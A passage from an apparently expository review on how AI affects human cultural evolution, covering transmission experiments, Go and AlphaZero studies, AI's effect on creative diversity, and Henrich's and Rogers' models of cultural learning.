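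(3/8) × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.09.

If learners instead see five players and copy the highest scorer, they need only one holder among the five to learn the strategy. With three holders in eight, 55 of the 56 possible groups of five include at least one. The table compares the expected shares, assuming that holders always score highest.

| Rounds of copying | Copying at random | Copying the best of five |
|---|---|---|
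| 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 26% | 69% |
| 2 | 18% | about 70% |
| 3 | 13% | about 70% |
| 4 | 9% | about 70% |

Nine per cent of eight agents is less than one agent, so in most populations the strategy would be gone. If agents copied at random, even perfect copying would not make it spread, because its expected share would stay at 3/8. The preprint's chart of the results sets the threshold at adoption by half of the last generation, which random copying from 3/8 would not be expected to reach.

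Machine discovery therefore depends on biased transmission by people. In the experiment, 86.7 per cent of learners chose the highest scorer on offer, a form of prestige bias. This preference could not spread the strategy until somebody held it, and people had only about a one in 600 chance of finding it themselves. The machines raised the share of holders from zero to three-eighths, and people then passed the strategy on by choosing to learn from high scorers.

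Preferential copying can also work against a discovery, as the dislike of losses did in the 2022 study. In the published simulation, the strategy did not spread or last when agents did not respond to differences in performance, or when luck made the scores unreliable.

### Ten years of Go

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Go, whose players have been learning from superhuman programs for about a decade. Researchers can score a move by using a strong program to estimate how much it changes the player's chance of winning. According to the review *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), move quality stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program using similar methods to AlphaGo's became available. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years at a gain of two percentage points. Younger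 players improved considerably more than older ones.

The improvement began about a year after AlphaGo publicly beat Lee Sedol, so watching a superhuman program play apparently taught people less than using one to analyze their own positions. A natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, which the review also describes, supports this interpretation. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is fairly good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, but weaker evidence of transmission between people, since the army players seem to have gained little from other players.

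In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues found that better decisions were associated with more novel ones after the programs arrived. Professionals departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game and more often.

A longer record makes the change look smaller. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. The analysis focused on Black's first move and White's reply, which largely determine what kind of game follows. The mix of these openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no new family of openings appeared. In the early twentieth century, by contrast, players abandoned openings that had been common for centuries and tried radically new ones.

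Both findings can hold because the studies measure different things. If two players begin exactly as they would have in 2010 and then depart from custom on the tenth move, their game would add to the novelty that Shin and colleagues counted but leave Beheim's main measure unchanged. The studies also cover different periods, and a rise that is large compared with recent decades can be modest compared with four centuries.

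The programs also had less to change in the opening, because generations of players had already found, through their own learning and copying, much of what the programs found. Programs that taught themselves without human games arrived at openings much like those professionals already used. Beheim suggests that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916, though not necessarily to those in 2016.

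Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, use the Go record to warn against inferring lasting change from short-term novelty. The warning is sensible, but the brief spike in 2018 does not show that players returned to their old habits. The measure compares each year's openings with the previous year's, so it would also have risen once and then fallen if players had adopted a new opening in 2018 and kept using it. The better evidence of continuity is that the families of openings remained the same.

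Neither study shows whether people could preserve the programs' ideas alone, because the programs have remained available. Professional Go players train with them daily, so a player who forgets an idea can relearn it from the program. In 2022, Brinkmann and colleagues simulated chains in which people and algorithms alternated at random and found that the algorithms' benefit could persist. Go today is more like those chains than like populations that lose their machines after one generation.

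### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Game-playing programs usually show players a good move without explaining the idea behind it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that taught itself chess. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The first test removed 97.6 per cent of candidates.

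Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, and later gives up its queen for a long-term advantage. A grandmaster who studied this concept called one of AlphaZero's plans "not natural", but solved two of four puzzles after studying the solutions, compared with none of four before.

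The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, although one solved only one more puzzle. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The study had few participants and no control group, so part of the gain may have come from easier puzzles in the later test or from the players expecting strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

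The study mainly addresses the second of the three conditions, and only half of it. It suggests that experts can learn some ideas that are unusual in human play, but nobody tested whether the grandmasters used those ideas in tournaments or taught them to others.

### Beyond a fourteen-minute task

The 2026 transmission experiment remains the most direct test of whether people preserve a machine's discovery, but half of the participants finished it in less than 14 minutes. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the study, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), refers to the beginning of an "age of machine culture", which is too broad a claim for the experiment alone to support.

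The experiment's most artificial feature may be that learners saw reliable average scores for everyone they could copy, with the best strategy scoring well above the rest. By contrast, a farmer who wants to copy her most successful neighbour has to separate skill from soil and weather, and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. Reputation can also outweigh results. Beheim describes a Go move that had a respectable record of wins in the early 1990s but vanished from professional play shortly after Go Seigen, one of the century's strongest players, criticised it.

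Participants also had an unusual incentive to teach well, because their bonus depended partly on how well their learners performed. People who compete may prefer to keep a machine's discovery to themselves.

The game also measured success only in points. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people may leave some strategies unexplored for good reasons, such as ethical objections. If the score didn't account for those objections, people who prefer to copy high scorers would spread these strategies as readily as any others.

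Finally, the game had a single best strategy, which the machines had already found, so people could preserve or lose it but not improve on it. The experiment therefore tests whether people preserve a machine's discovery, not whether they can alter it and pass on something better. Go would be better for studying such improvements, because its players can develop the programs' ideas further and nobody knows what perfect play looks like.

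## Do AI-generated variants widen or narrow human culture?

In a planning game with one best strategy, a population does well if everybody copies it. Stories, designs and research ideas have no single best version, and a culture that settles on a few good ones may have less to build on later. Researchers disagree about whether AI narrows culture in this way, and Youngblood and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far one item departs from earlier ones, while diversity is how much the items in a set differ from each other.

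AI can raise novelty and lower diversity at the same time. If 100 writers each pick one of 100 familiar plots at random, any two of them have a 1 per cent chance of sharing a plot. If 30 of them instead take the same unfamiliar plot from a chatbot, those 30 stories become more novel, but the chance that two writers share a plot rises to about 9 per cent.

LLMs can narrow the range of ideas across people because their answers cluster around the most probable ones and many people use the same few models. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every unaided idea was unique, but 94 per cent of the ideas that people developed with ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another study they describe, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different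 tool, but different people's ideas were more alike, so someone looking only at their own work would have no reason to notice the narrowing.

### Writing with a shared source

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had help. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1 per cent and ratings of usefulness (roughly, whether the story could become a publishable book) by 9 per cent. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

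The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.9 points with one AI idea and 0.7 points with five. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories, so the effect is modest. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while the range of stories narrows.

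The effect of AI on cultural diversity depends largely on what people use it for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received AI-generated metaphors, and some wrote their own metaphors and used AI only to help explain them. The metaphors were less diverse when AI supplied them. People who used AI only for the explanations produced metaphors about as diverse as those written without AI, although their explanations became more similar in style. Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more diverse as a group than native speakers', but this difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas.

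Dong and Yakura also replaced the writers with models prompted to answer as people with the same backgrounds. The best of these simulations reached only 75 per cent of the diversity of the unaided human pool. Yet *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect* (2026), which extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment, found that plots from ten varied personas did not make people's stories more alike. The results are compatible because a set of AI ideas may be less varied than what people write unaided but still varied enough to start them in different directions.

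### When people see each other's ideas

In all these experiments, people worked separately and the researchers pooled the results. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) instead passed ideas from earlier participants to later ones. Their 844 volunteers read example ideas and then suggested creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre. In some chains, all the examples came from earlier participants, and in others ChatGPT supplied some of them. A high proportion of AI examples made the pool of human ideas more diverse but did not make individual ideas more original.

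The findings contradict Doshi and Hauser less than they seem to. People who work alone share no source except the culture they grew up in, so giving them another tends to make their work more alike. People who read each other's ideas already share a source. In the chains without AI, people's ideas converged on what they had read, and AI examples seem to have interrupted this by adding outside material. AI therefore tends to narrow the range of ideas when it replaces independent thought, and can widen it when it replaces copying from the same few people. Ashkinaze and colleagues also point out that their volunteers saw AI ideas without asking for them, unlike people in most other studies.

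In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged 879 people and GPT-4o in grids of 25 places. Over 25 rounds, participants chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Every grid began with the same story, about a man named John whose cat has his missing key. All-AI networks produced the most diverse stories at first but gradually converged on themes such as the cosmos. Mixed networks started out less diverse than the all-AI networks but ended as the most diverse, while all-human networks were the least diverse overall. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a larger follow-up with 1,363 people, again found the most diversity in mixed networks, and some benefit from mixing different AI models.

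Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found the opposite ranking for all-human and all-AI groups. They divided story writing into planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a fresh GPT-4 Turbo agent at each stage. Across 427 stories, those from all-AI chains were rated more creative than those from all-human chains (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7) but were much less diverse (0.19 against 0.53, on a scale where 0 means identical).

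The results probably differ because Shiiku and colleagues gave everyone a finished story, whereas Li and colleagues gave each chain only a short prompt. People tended to keep John and the cat, so their stories stayed close to the original and to each other. When they started from a prompt, different people made different plans, while the AI agents' plans clustered. In two separate AI chains, for example, a researcher treats a conscious machine as compensation for losing his daughter. Diversity is limited when people all receive the same thing and preserve it, or when a model starts every chain afresh and gives similar answers. The two studies also measured diversity differently, which may explain some of the contrast.

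Li and colleagues then gave people a single role in otherwise automated chains. Diversity in the final stories was 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when they planned, 0.28 when they wrote the first draft and 0.21 when they only reviewed. Planning was the best compromise between diversity and creativity because it kept creativity ratings close to the all-AI level, while human revision appeared to lower them. Reviewers had little effect because the AI agents seldom acted on their comments. A person who supplies a standard but does not change the story may therefore have little influence on what the next learner inherits.

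But diversity is not always an advantage. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, had 503 people and AI agents guess hidden words and scored each guess on how close it was in meaning. People working alone made the most varied guesses (86 per cent were distinct, compared with 58 per cent in mixed groups and 37 per cent in all-AI groups), but mixed groups scored highest. The AI agents almost always searched near the best guess they had received, which helped once a person had found a promising area but left them stuck when nobody had. All-human groups caught up in the last rounds, so the mixed groups' advantage was mainly speed.

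### Novel images that nobody builds on

Artbreeder, a website where people use AI to combine and alter images, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It holds daily "remix parties", each of which begins with a single image. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analysed 130,882 images from 368 of these parties. More novel images received more likes, but users were less likely to build on them. Over the course of a party, the images became less novel and appeared to converge on common themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

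A novel image doesn't contribute to later images unless someone builds on it, even if many people admire it. Here biased transmission favours variants that are easy to alter, which reduces some of the novelty that people and AI produce together. But the measured effects are tiny. Novelty fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in the time since the party began. The study also didn't compare these parties with ones that did not use AI, and human transmission chains often simplify what they pass on, so the decline is weak evidence about AI's own effect.

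### A model of lost variation

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether less variation slows cultural progress. The usual starting point for that question is a model by Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, by a typical copying loss α. Their results also have a spread, β, owing to mistakes, luck and experiments, so a few learners may surpass the person they copied. The next generation copies the best of them. Mean skill changes each generation by

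−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger population helps because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. With α/β = 7, skill grows only if the population size N exceeds about 616. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost bone tools and other technologies after rising seas cut them off from Australia, leaving them fewer people to learn from.

If AI made learners' results more uniform, reducing β by a fifth, the population needed for growth would rise from 616 to about 3,500. But AI can also make skills easier to acquire. If it halved α as well, the population needed would fall to about 45. The effect of AI therefore depends on how much it reduces α and β.

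Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, extend the model to two ways of using AI. People who use it as a complement ask for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while people who use it as a substitute let it produce most of the result. Zhong and colleagues assume that both uses reduce copying loss (α) and spread (β), and that substitution reduces them more. In their main example, complement use lowers α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while substitute use halves both. The table applies Henrich's formula to these figures, with their starting values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and N = 1,000, and assumes that everybody uses AI in the same way.

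| Use of AI | Average learner's skill relative to the person copied | Growth in mean skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | −0.36 | 1.37 |

Learners who use AI as a substitute come closest, on average, to matching the person they copy, but a population of them improves only half as fast because it produces fewer exceptional results for the next generation to copy. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, populations with substitute users did better at first, but those with complement users overtook them after 18 generations. When people could adopt the habits of anyone more skilled, substitution spread to everyone. Complement use could prevail if people learned mostly within their own group, because groups that preserved more variation eventually outperformed the others. In one set of runs, this required over 90 per cent of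 learning about how to use AI to happen within the group.

More generally, AI slows growth when the proportional reduction in β, divided by the proportional reduction in α, exceeds

α / [β(0.577 + ln N)].

With the table's values, this limit is 0.27. Complement use (0.25) is just below it, and substitute use (1) is far above it. For a skill that is harder to copy, with α/β = 7, the limit is 0.94, so AI could reduce spread almost as much as copying loss without slowing progress. The limit falls as N rises, so in larger populations a smaller reduction in spread is enough to slow progress, for a given reduction in copying loss.

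Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that neither their model nor Henrich's has strong quantitative support from data. Also, β measures differences in skill, whereas the story experiments measured differences in content, and two equally good stories can be completely different. The closest evidence on skill is Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI helped weaker writers and left the best about where they were, which narrows the spread by raising the bottom. In Henrich's model, progress depends on the best results, so raising the weakest ones would do no harm as long as the best remained as good and people could still identify them.

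### Copying without learning

Even if AI's answers are varied and good, they can go out of date. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a model in which some individuals learn about a changing world for themselves, while others copy, which takes less effort. Copiers do better while most people are learning for themselves, so they multiply. As they do, fewer people observe the world directly, more copied information is out of date, and copying becomes less useful. The mix settles when both groups do equally well. Since those who learn for themselves do no better than before, the population as a whole has gained nothing from copying. This result is called Rogers' paradox.

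*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) models an AI system that takes no effort to consult and matches the average knowledge of the population. The share of people whose behaviour suited the current world settled at about 58 per cent, the same as without AI. Making AI relatively easier or more reliable to copy from did not change this. Blocking access whenever people could expect to do better alone made them rely on AI less but did not improve the population's knowledge.

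What did help was checking. In this version, people consulted the AI system and learned for themselves if its answer was wrong. If the answer is right 58 per cent of the time and a person's own attempt succeeds 63 per cent of the time, the combined chance of success is

1 − (0.42 × 0.37) ≈ 0.84.

The calculation assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer without effort, though this is often the hardest part. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) uses a similar simulation and reports another solution, which is to direct each learner to a suitable person or AI system.

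Rogers' copiers do not alter what they receive. Guided variation avoids this problem because the same person copies and then learns, but in its simplified model, the population falls further behind a moving optimum as people do less of the learning. If the optimum moves one point each generation and learners cover a tenth of the remaining distance, the population ends up 9 points behind. If they cover a twentieth, it ends up 19 points behind, and if they accept whatever they receive, the gap grows without limit.

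AI systems could do some of this learning instead. When Collins and colleagues let the AI system learn directly from the world, easily and reliably, the population's knowledge improved substantially whether or not people checked the system's answers. When the system often drew wrong conclusions, it made the population worse off unless people checked. This is a reason to rely on AI more in areas such as mathematics, where a computer can verify a result, than in areas where errors take years to appear.

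People may also lose the ability to check. In another simulation, each use of AI reduced a person's chance of learning successfully alone by a tenth, leaving it at about a third of its original value after ten uses. When people could copy only from AI, the population's knowledge fell below the level it had reached with checking and no loss of skill. When people could also learn from each other, with a larger penalty but no loss of skill, the population gradually turned away from AI and kept its knowledge high, because those who learned from other people did better and became more common. To make the same change, actual users would have to notice their skills declining while AI was still there to make up for the loss.
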